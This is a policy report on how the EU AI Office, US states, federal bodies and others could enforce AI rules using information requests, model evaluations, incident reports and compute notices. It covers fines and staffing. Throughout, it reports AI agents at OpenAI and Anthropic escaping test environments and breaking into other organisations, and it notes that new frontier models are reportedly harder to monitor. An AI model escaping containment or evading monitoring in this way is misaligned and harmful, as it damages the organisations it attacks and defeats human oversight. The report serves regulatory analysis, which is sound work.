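# Can regulators turn AI audits, incident reports and compute data into enforcement?

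## What do AI regulators receive, and what must they do to enforce with it?

In this report, AI regulation means the law under which public authorities supervise the companies that build advanced AI models. In the European Union that law is the AI Act. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can perform a wide range of tasks. Developers of the most capable ones, which the Act classes as carrying systemic risk, have extra duties. Several US states have also passed laws. The EU and state laws require developers to give the authorities documents and accident reports, in some places notices of computing power, and sometimes access to the model itself. After receiving this information, an authority enforces the law by establishing that a company broke a rule and imposing an order, a penalty or a binding commitment.

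An authority can hold much of this information and still be unable to act on it. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own, using software tools) had left their test environments and broken into other organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists on 9 November that both companies had reported the incidents to the AI Office, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She also said the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. So the AI Office had written to both companies again on 6 November. It asked how many incidents there had been, what kind had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed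 since, according to DN's report on the same briefing, *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

A month later, a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg, in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027. By then, about five months had passed since OpenAI's disclosure.

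### Audit access, incident reports and compute reports

Audit access is the right or permission to inspect a developer's model, records, staff or premises, directly or through an appointed expert. In the EU, *Article 92* of the AI Act (European Commission's online text) lets the AI Office evaluate a model when documents alone do not settle whether the provider complied, or when it is investigating a systemic risk. The Office can demand access through an API, the connection by which outside software sends queries to a model, or ask for source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, allows access to include the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves), the machines that host it, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have.

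An incident report is a notice from a developer to an authority that its AI system caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. Under *Article 55*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act, providers of models with systemic risk must track serious incidents and report the relevant information, with possible remedies, to the AI Office "without undue delay". The notices that OpenAI and Anthropic sent about their escaped agents are an example. The Commission has published a template for such reports, which it said would make them more consistent, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*. The company still writes the answers to the template's standard questions.

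A compute report is a notice of the computing power that a developer or data-centre owner holds, plans to use or has used. In the EU, the European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the Act's compute threshold, or of learning that it will. The notice can therefore arrive before the model exists, because training takes considerable planning and developers allocate the compute in advance, according to a recital to the Act reprinted on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52* page.

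### Training compute and FLOP

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its weights in response to data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations or FLOP, in a training run. It grows with the size of the model, the amount of data and the number of times the developer reuses that data. The EU threshold is 10^25 FLOP. A single hypothetical chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need more than 300 years to reach it. Ten thousand of these chips, doing useful work 40% of the time, would need about 29 days.

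Compute appeals to people who design regulation because it is easier to observe than data or algorithms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that outsiders can detect a large training run because it uses thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. It adds that computing power is easy to measure, while data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to control. But the paper lists compulsory compute reporting under "visibility". Under "enforcement" it lists other measures, such as physical limits on how chips connect to each other, or training runs that cannot start without several parties' consent. An authority can learn from a compute report that somebody has trained, or will train, a large model, but not whether the model is dangerous or whether the developer neglected a duty.

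### From information to penalty

To turn a document into a lasting penalty, an authority has to do seven things: receive the information, check that it is true and complete, interpret it technically, match it to a legal duty, decide, defend the decision on appeal, and check that the company complied. A case can return to an earlier step, or end early with a commitment from the company. The EU procedure is the example here because it is the most fully written out.

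To receive information, a regulator needs case handlers, a secure portal and a law that obliges someone to send it. If a company has not volunteered information, the AI Office can request it under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, the deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The Commission treats a file as never received if it will not open, contains malware or carries a signature that the Commission cannot verify. The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other firms' models, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers.

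Checking a company's account is harder, and the AI Office was stuck at this step in November. An authority that has only the company's account cannot tell whether it is complete. It needs a second source, such as system logs, a whistleblower or the victim's own records, and investigators who know which logs to ask for. The law makes a bad answer punishable in itself, and under Article 91 a company stays responsible for what its lawyers send on its behalf. The threat of punishment works on a company that would rather not tell what it knows, but it does much less when the company doesn't know, and Virkkunen said that companies sometimes seem unaware of what their own agents are doing.

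Regulators must then work out what the material means. In the OpenAI case more than 700 agents took part, and DN describes tens of thousands of messages between them. The legal case depends on whether a safeguard failed, an engineer misconfigured the test environment, or the model found a route that nobody could have foreseen. Working this out takes engineers who have tested models of this kind, enough hardware to run them and a secure place to do it. If the European Commission lacks the people, it may appoint independent experts, after checking any contracts they have had with the provider or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. It may also make the provider switch off logging during an evaluation, to the extent needed to protect the test's integrity and confidentiality, because the provider could otherwise watch what the evaluators try.

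The AI Act requires providers to assess and mitigate risks, secure their models and report incidents. An agent's escape breaches the Act only if the provider failed in one of these duties, which lawyers must establish with help from engineers. Euronews, in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers dispute its reach. The companies can point to the Act's exemptions for research, but Article 55 covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use. Bloomberg's sources described a possible theory along those lines, in which the incidents count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. No court has ruled on it. The Commission must also find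 that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, under the European Commission's *Article 101*, and the evidence for that is more likely to be in internal emails and risk assessments than in the model.

Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for giving an incomplete answer, or refusing access to a model, as for breaking the Act's main duties. These charges are easier to prove, so a regulator that cannot prove a company managed risk badly may still be able to fine it for one of them.

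The Commission must follow a set procedure to reach a decision. It may investigate before it opens proceedings. In urgent cases, with a risk of serious damage, it may also order interim measures before opening proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, on a prima facie finding that the provider broke the law. Before it can fine the provider, it must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. The provider can ask to see the file, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can read nearly all of it without redactions. The Commission therefore needs a case team that can write up its findings clearly, and staff who can separate other companies' trade secrets from the rest of the file. The time limits are fairly long. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and every request for information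 restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time in court.

On appeal, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. By then, the company's experts will have read the evaluation closely. A test that the authority cannot repeat, or that it ran on a slightly different version of the model, will look weak to judges. So from the start, the authority needs to preserve model versions, record settings and have witnesses who can explain a result to people who have never trained a model.

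The last step is checking compliance, which is easy to forget once the decision has been announced. The Commission has five years after the decision becomes final to collect the fine, and someone must test whether the promised fix works. Testing requires renewed access and at least some staff still working on the case. The Commission can reopen the proceedings if a company breaks a binding commitment or if the case was closed on the basis of misleading information.

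### The expected penalty

How much should all this worry a company? The basic formula of deterrence gives a first answer:

expected penalty = chance of detection × chance of proof × size of penalty

Here "proof" means getting a detected violation through a decision and an appeal. To use illustrative numbers, a company with a yearly turnover of €20 billion faces an EU fine cap of 3%, or €600 million. If the authority has a 20% chance of detecting a violation and a 50% chance of proving one it has detected, the expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.5 × €600 million, or €60 million. If delaying a release to finish safety tests would lose the company €100 million, it would expect to lose less by skipping them.

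Doubling the chance of detection to 40% raises the expected penalty to €120 million, and so does doubling the chance of proof to 100%. Doubling both raises it to €240 million. A legislature would have to raise the cap from 3% to 12% to reach €240 million without improving detection or proof.

The chance of proof is the product of the success rates of five steps: checking, interpreting, matching, deciding and defending on appeal. If each step succeeds 87% of the time, the chance of proof is about 50%. If the rate for technical interpretation alone drops to 30%, say because nobody at the authority can read the logs, the chance of proof falls to about 17% and the expected penalty to roughly €21 million, even though the law and the cap are unchanged.

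The formula assumes the maximum fine, but the Commission must scale a fine to the gravity and duration of the violation and may well set it far lower. The formula also omits orders and damage to reputation, though customers and investors can react to an investigation that never ends in a fine. If our imaginary company earns a fifth of its turnover in the EU, a three-month order that stopped its sales there would cost it about €1 billion in revenue, more than the maximum fine.

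It also omits companies that cooperate without facing a penalty. The duties on general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Most of the relevant providers still signed the code of practice on how to meet those duties, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. This is weak evidence of goodwill, because the providers knew the enforcement powers were coming.

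### Regulators and testing institutes

Some of the best-known public bodies in AI safety are not regulators. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests advanced models but has no enforcement powers. CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre (called CAISI until autumn 2026), tests models by agreement with their developers. Neither body can penalise anyone, so the size of penalty in the formula is zero for both.

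These institutes can still help with enforcement, because they do the technical interpretation that an ordinary regulator is worst equipped to do. But an institute that works by agreement sees only what the developer agrees to show, and it cannot compel a developer that declines. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that voluntary guidance can explain a practice in more detail than a statute does, yet carry no penalty for a company that ignores it. It also notes that no one can carry out a binding rule without mandates and budgets.

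An institute's finding can lead to a penalty only if a body with legal powers takes it up. That body may have to obtain the evidence again under its own authority if the testing agreement restricts what the institute can share. In the EU, the Commission can both evaluate a model, through its AI Office under Article 92, and impose a fine based on the findings.

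## What powers do AI regulators have, and how have they used them?

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. By early December it had publicly used only one of them, the formal request for information. It can also evaluate a model, require changes to it, have it taken off the market and fine the provider. US states can sue for much smaller sums under their AI laws, and the federal government depends mostly on what companies agree to do.

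The EU powers do not yet cover every model. Providers of models that went on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor, the blog of a law firm that advises technology companies. An investigator therefore has to establish which model was involved and when it went on the market before asking whether the provider neglected a duty.

### The EU's powers, article by article

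The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's preferred first step, with formal powers for cases where dialogue falls short. In these informal talks, engineers can ask follow-up questions the same day, and a company may speak more freely when it isn't preparing for a hearing. But Article 101's fines for misleading answers apply only to formal requests, so a company risks less by being vague in an informal dialogue.

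Article 91 lets the Commission request the documents that the Act already requires a provider to write, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. For every general-purpose model, those documents include technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also document their risk assessments, incidents and cybersecurity. According to the European Commission's current text, the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, which advises the AI Office, can ask the Commission to send a request when the panel needs information for its own work.

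Under Article 92, the AI Office or its experts can evaluate a model by testing it themselves. According to the European Commission's text, an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk will typically follow an alert from the scientific panel. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission then issues a decision specifying the access it wants and the deadline.

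Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, that decision can set a minimum connection speed and require the ability to inspect and alter the system's state during a test. At ten queries a minute, an evaluation that needs a million queries would take about ten weeks, so a provider could grant access and still make the test impractical. The regulation forbids constraints that materially impede an evaluation. If the Commission wants outside experts, it can appoint members of the scientific panel directly, choose from a list it has compiled through an open call, or buy the work through public procurement. The provider can object that an expert isn't independent.

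Article 93 covers corrective measures, and its wording creates a difficulty for safety cases. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can request three things:

- measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU;
- measures to reduce a risk, where an Article 92 evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk;
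- restriction of the model's availability, its withdrawal from the market, or its recall.

The first item omits Article 55, which contains the safety duties for the most capable models, so the Commission must evaluate a model before it can make the company repair a weak safeguard. It can fine a provider for breaching Article 55 based on documents alone, but the fine would not by itself specify the repair. A recall does not require an evaluation and need only be "necessary and appropriate". But a recall without any testing would be hard to defend in court, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

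Although the article speaks of "requesting" measures, a provider that ignores such a request can face a fine.

The Commission can also settle a case with a provider of a model with systemic risk. Before requesting measures, the AI Office may open a formal conversation with the provider, called a structured dialogue. If the provider offers during this dialogue to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare the matter closed. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this with EU competition law, where companies can end an investigation by changing their conduct without any finding that they broke the law. Settling would let the AI Office avoid the hardest parts of a case, such as proving negligence or persuading a court that the Act covers escapes during testing, but it would leave the legal question open for the next company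 to contest. Accepting vague promises would be worse, since Christoph expects providers to take them as a sign that the Office wants to avoid confrontation.

Article 101 caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026. Christoph estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The €15 million cap applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million, so a provider with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of its turnover.

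Article 101 sets no lower ceiling for ignoring a request for information or refusing access to a model, although Christoph gives one of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. Those figures appear to come from Article 99(5), which Mondaq describes as the penalty for giving false information about AI systems to national authorities or to the bodies that certify products. For Alphabet, the lower ceiling would reduce the maximum fine for ignoring a request from more than €9 billion to about €3 billion, a difference that would matter to a company deciding whether to hand over damaging documents.

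It is less clear what the Commission could do about a company that keeps refusing. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments", which regulators usually charge for each day of delay, but the paragraph granting the power to penalise mentions only fines. A longer refusal can raise the fine, but a daily charge would put more direct pressure on a company hoping to wait out an investigation.

The AI Office has stronger investigative powers over some products than over the models inside them. Amendments to the Act in 2026 gave it sole authority over AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, and over those built into very large online platforms and search engines. According to Mondaq, the Office can inspect company premises and interview people when investigating these systems. Articles 91 to 93 give it no equivalent powers over models. The same engineers may work on a chatbot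 and its underlying model in the same building, so the amendments could eventually lead to a dispute over whether evidence from inspecting the chatbot can support a case about the model.

### The requests of August 2026

The Commission first used these powers by sending two sets of questions. Commissioner Virkkunen announced this in an interview with Euractiv published on 26 August, *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

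One set, on safety and security, went to some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission asked what physical security and cybersecurity they had to stop people or AI from stealing their models. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored a model after release. Virkkunen said some providers had not received these questions because the AI Office had already been in close dialogue with them.

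The other set went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and training data. Virkkunen said these companies had either not published the required summary of their training data or not answered informal questions about copyright. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia.

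The copyright questions are easier for an enforcer because anyone can check whether a company has published a summary. Judging whether a laboratory's defences would stop a capable thief or a capable model requires people who understand those defences. The Commission's first fine could well come from copyright paperwork, even though the escaped agents attracted most of the attention.

Mätzler dates the requests to Monday 24 August, while Mondaq dates them to Saturday 29 August. Mondaq's date cannot be right for the first requests, because Euractiv and Borak had both reported them by 26 August. Mätzler's date also fits Virkkunen's statement that the Commission had acted that week.

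### What a "simple" request requires

According to Mätzler, the August documents were titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company does not have to answer a simple request, though the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. It must answer only if the Commission issues the request as a formal decision. Mondaq describes the same arrangement for the AI systems that the AI Office supervises under Article 75 of the AI Act.

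But the August requests concerned models, and Article 91 makes no such distinction. Under it, the provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply. Months earlier, Virkkunen had told a questioner that requests and, where necessary, model access would "become mandatory" in August 2026, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

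In practice, the Commission may be more patient than the law requires. Euractiv reported that it can follow an unanswered request with a second one, and that a company which ignores the second risks a fine. The Commission has a legal reason to be cautious, because Article 91 obliges it to warn the recipient about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers but does not mention a warning about fines for silence. A company fined for ignoring a letter headed "simple" could argue that the Commission never gave it fair notice. A second, more explicit request would remove that argument but add a few weeks to the process.

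The text still better supports the view that providers had to answer the first request completely and truthfully. A company that took "simple" to mean "optional" would be relying on the rules for AI systems, which the August requests did not cite.

### From August to December

In September the Commission said it was building its own secure test environments to examine advanced models without relying on the providers' accounts. It was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relayed a report by the German technology site Heise. The Commission would not say which model versions it had in mind. An evaluation under Article 92 will need such an environment, so the announcement suggests that the Commission was not yet fully equipped to carry out these evaluations.

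On 9 October Virkkunen convened the scientific panel and told it of incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. In these incidents, AI agents had attacked companies and websites in Europe, Australia and the United States. The Commission had earlier confirmed sending requests for information to more than 30 companies without naming any, as cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* notes, but in October Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic.

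This was an investigation in the everyday sense, as several outlets described it, but the Commission had not opened formal proceedings, the step that can end in a fine. It could still test a model or demand more documents without opening proceedings.

A Commission official also told reporters that the Commission would not enforce the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Punto Informatico calls this a broad interpretation and expects companies to fight it. Under this interpretation, the Act would cover an agent that reached a European company but might not cover one that broke only into American servers, which is why the Commission keeps asking which incidents touched Europe.

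Besides the number and location of incidents, the Commission's follow-up questions of 6 November covered reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. If a company says monitoring has become harder, the Commission can ask why it released the model or kept running it. The Commission can also punish a company for giving a misleading answer if it denies the problem and its internal documents show otherwise.

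The reported dates of these exchanges differ. Bloomberg placed the questions about the escaped agents in October, whereas ECO's account of Virkkunen's briefing puts them in November. *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*, an article on the French news site KultureGeek, reports two requests to each company and replies on 24 November. One general request in August and one about the incidents in November would fit that count. No other outlet appears to have confirmed the date of the replies, but if it is right, the companies took 18 days to respond.

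Three organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, published an open letter asking EU leaders to follow the requests with the rest of the Commission's powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also asked for the capacity to check providers' claims about compute and test results because, as Uuk summarises it, the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The second request matters more for the safety cases, because the Commission can send a stronger letter at any time but cannot order a mitigation measure under Article 93 until somebody has evaluated the model.

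By early December the Commission had announced no evaluation, corrective measure, binding commitment or fine under these provisions. Christoph compares this with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Its duties for the largest platforms took effect in August 2023, and the Commission opened formal proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months. None of the early proceedings led to a fine in the first year. If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, as Bloomberg's sources expect, it will have done so four to five months after its powers began. That is a normal pace for Brussels, but the companies release new models faster, so the model in a case may no longer be on sale when the Commission reaches a decision.

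The AI Office can also learn about violations through its whistleblower tool and its channel for downstream companies, which build products on another firm's model. It promises confidentiality to users of both, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Downstream companies have a statutory right to complain, and Mondaq expects well-supported complaints to become a basis for further requests. These companies might notice a false claim in the technical documentation, but they would rarely know about an agent that escaped inside the developer's laboratory. The Office would need employees or victims to report such an escape.

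### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU threshold, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. They also send the California Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The office also receives incident reports.

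Only the state's attorney general can sue, not the Office of Emergency Services. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation and applies only to large developers that fail to publish a required document, make a false statement, fail to report an incident or break their own framework.

The last of these helps a prosecutor because the attorney general only has to persuade a court that the company broke its own promise, not that a safety practice was inadequate by some general standard. It also gives companies a reason to promise little, because a framework that commits a developer to "appropriate testing" is much harder to break than one that names the tests and the result that would stop a release.

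SB 53 gives no state official a right to test a model. The attorney general can subpoena documents and witnesses under general investigative powers, but would need a reason to investigate, most likely from an incident report, a whistleblower or the press.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so in early December 2026 nobody could yet enforce its main duties. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. The information goes to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers and already supervises companies continuously. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

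Illinois's SB 315 adds a requirement for independent audits from 2028, which neither California nor New York has. An auditor can compare a company's published framework with its internal records. Under a law like SB 53, the state has to prove that the two differ, which an official cannot do with the published framework alone.

State penalties are much smaller than European ones. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, or 0.005% of revenue, while the EU maximum is 3%, or $600 million. The attorney general would have to prove 600 separate violations to reach that amount. A $1 million fine will not change a company's decision about when to release a model, but a public lawsuit might, because it would force the company to hand over internal documents and defend its safety record in court.

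Virkkunen said in November that several US states were already investigating the escaped agents, according to ECO's report. She did not name them.

### The US federal government

Federal policy in 2026 has relied on developers' consent. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary framework for giving the government access to advanced models. Declining to take part breaks no law, so the government has no violation to penalise.

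On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for safety, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor who finds a serious problem can tell the company's board, but the accord doesn't give any authority the power to act on the finding.

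The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can demand documents and testimony and ask a court to enforce the demand. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories, according to Reuters's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The FTC's main legal tool is a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which it could use against a company that advertised safeguards it did not have. In principle, a company that publicly promised an external audit under the White House accord and then skipped it could face the same charge, so the accord may be slightly more enforceable than it appears.

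The FTC's powers fit these cases imperfectly. It generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive or unfair practice. Instead, it usually obtains an order forbidding the conduct, and penalties follow if the company violates it. The FTC would also have to show that a statement misled consumers or that a practice harmed them. An agent breaking into another company's servers during a private test does not clearly fit either description.

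### The United Kingdom and China

No UK law gives a regulator powers specifically over advanced AI models. UK AISI tests these models with the developers' cooperation, while existing regulators apply their own laws. For instance, the Information Commissioner can investigate a developer's use of personal data and impose fines, but cannot act against a dangerous model that handles personal data lawfully. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator, both of which remain proposals.

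China's authorities have wide powers over public AI services. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a provider whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithms. During an inspection, the provider must explain the source, size and type of its training data, and officials can order it to correct problems or suspend the service. The rules deal mainly with content and services offered to the public, so they would apply more readily to a chatbot that spreads forbidden material than to an agent that escapes from a private test.

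| Authority | Information it receives | Compulsory power | Action or status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, through the AI Office | Model documentation, compute notices, incident reports, complaints | Information requests, model evaluations, corrective measures, recall, fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Requests to more than 30 companies in August; further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November; no announced evaluation or fine |
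| California: Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | Incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use | Attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation | SB 53 in force since January 2026 |
| New York: Department of Financial Services and attorney general | Safety frameworks, incident reports | Attorney general can sue for up to $1 million, then $3 million | RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
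| Illinois | Independent audits under SB 315 | Mandatory audits | Audits begin in 2028 |
| Federal Trade Commission | Whatever it demands in an investigation | Demands for documents and testimony; orders against unfair or deceptive practices | Industry-wide investigation confirmed in September |
| CAISSI | Model access by agreement | None | Voluntary testing |
| UK AISI | Model access by agreement | None | Voluntary testing |
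| Chinese authorities | Security assessments, algorithm registrations, training-data details | Inspections, correction orders, suspension of services | Interim measures in force since August 2023 |

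## Do regulators have enough qualified staff?

When the European Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, its AI Office had 145 employees. Of these, 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). These 72 people can send questions to dozens of companies and can probably pursue a case or two, but they could not test every new frontier model for every risk that the AI Act covers. Many EU countries were still setting up their own authorities in spring 2026. By November, the US government's testing centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing research.

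### The AI Office since 2024

The Office had about 85 staff in December 2024, and only about 30 of them worked on implementing the AI Act, according to *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024) by Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act. By September 2025 it had more than 125 staff, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The Office said then that it planned to recruit another 35 people by the end of the year.

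Ten months later it had 145 people, about 20 more than before, although it had planned to hire 35 in less than four months. Departures may explain part of the shortfall.

Counts of the safety unit, which examines the most advanced models, vary slightly. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) put it at 36 people in late July, two days before Soares reported 38. According to Agence Europe, Commissioner Virkkunen told an MEP earlier in 2026 that the unit had over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The New York Times reported about 40 in late September, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026). The sources probably counted the same team on different days or used different rules about whom to include.

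The Next Web's headline contrasts the new powers with a unit of 36 people, which makes the Office look smaller than it is. A case also needs lawyers and case handlers, and the 34 people in regulation and compliance presumably do much of that work, though they can't replace an engineer who can read an agent's logs.

The Office's workload has grown along with its staff. The 2026 amendments to the Act made the Office responsible for many AI systems as well as models, and Christoph expected this to stretch it further. The Next Web reported that five MEPs from several political groups, including Voss, had warned the Commission on 18 May that the Office's resources were not growing in line with its tasks.

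### The 38 extra posts

On 31 July the Associated Press reported that the EU was adding 38 people to the Office, who would begin monitoring AI companies (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, published in Fortune). A reader could easily conclude that these people had already been hired.

The Commission had proposed the 38 posts, but they depended on the EU's 2027 budget, according to Soares. The Commission had advertised contract positions in the compliance and safety units and expected about 40 to become available during 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The two reports probably describe the same posts. Advertising early would let the Commission choose candidates before it has the money to employ them.

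The 2027 budget year begins on 1 January, so its funds cannot have paid for any new staff by early December 2026. If the Commission fills all 38 posts, the two units will grow by about half, from 72 people to 110. If it opens formal proceedings over the escaped agents before the new staff arrive, it will have to start with its existing staff.

### Why hiring is slow

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that supervising AI agents takes deep technical expertise and costly investment, which governments struggle to provide. The AI Office's most obvious obstacle is pay. Transformer found that the Office's job advertisements in 2025 offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year. EU staff pay little tax, so the offer is better than it looks, and it compares well with academic salaries. But technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million.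 András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that the EU's rigid pay scales leave little room to offer more for a rare skill.

The Commission also recruits from a small pool. Its staff must be EU citizens, and it is under pressure to balance 27 nationalities. Baneth doubted that any written rule requires this balance and thought it was more likely an unspoken political wish. Even an unwritten rule can slow hiring, and a manager can't easily ask for an exemption from it. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, told Transformer that few AI experts have European nationality. Many of them move to the United States for the pay, or choose cities such as London and Paris over Brussels.

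Recruitment also takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs before they hear back, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce risks from AI. Senior posts have taken longer to fill. Applications for the Office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but that post and the head of the safety unit were both vacant in September 2025. By August 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, as adviser, Politis reported.

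Some of the people the Office hires leave. At least two moved to the UK AI Security Institute in 2025, according to Transformer. But the Office has also attracted a researcher from that institute and another employee from Google, so some qualified people will accept lower pay to work there. A unit of 38 still has few people to spare. If the only engineer who has read 10,000 messages between escaped agents resigns halfway through a case, someone else has to read them from the beginning.

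### The British and American testing institutes

UK AISI has grown much faster. It had over 150 staff in December 2024, according to Voss. In August 2025 it had about 250, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. It can pay more than the British civil service usually does, and it can hire people of almost any nationality for many technical roles. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that the government had set it up to work like a start-up, free of much of the usual bureaucracy. It began with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million.

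For testing frontier models, UK AISI has 90 technical staff and the AI Office's safety unit has 38 people, a British lead of a little over two to one, although the British figure is almost a year older. This is a better comparison for that work than the one Voss used to argue that the UK had five times the EU's capacity for AI oversight, which set UK AISI's entire staff against the 30 people at the AI Office who worked on the Act. UK AISI also has no law to enforce, so its engineers don't spend time preparing files that a company's lawyers will challenge.

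CAISI, the American counterpart of UK AISI, receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). If an engineer costs $250,000 a year in salary and overheads (an illustrative figure), $10 million would pay for 40 engineers and leave nothing for testing hardware.

Its leadership has also been unstable. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute has been acting director since. Other staff have left too. The centre has stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why it had stopped.

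Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money. CAISI's weakness matters for enforcement because a federal or state lawyer with a case against an AI company has few other sources of technical help in government.

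### National and state authorities

Each EU country must name authorities to supervise AI systems on its market. These authorities can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines. Countries had until 2 August 2025 to name them, along with a single contact point for the public and other authorities. By March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 countries, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service.

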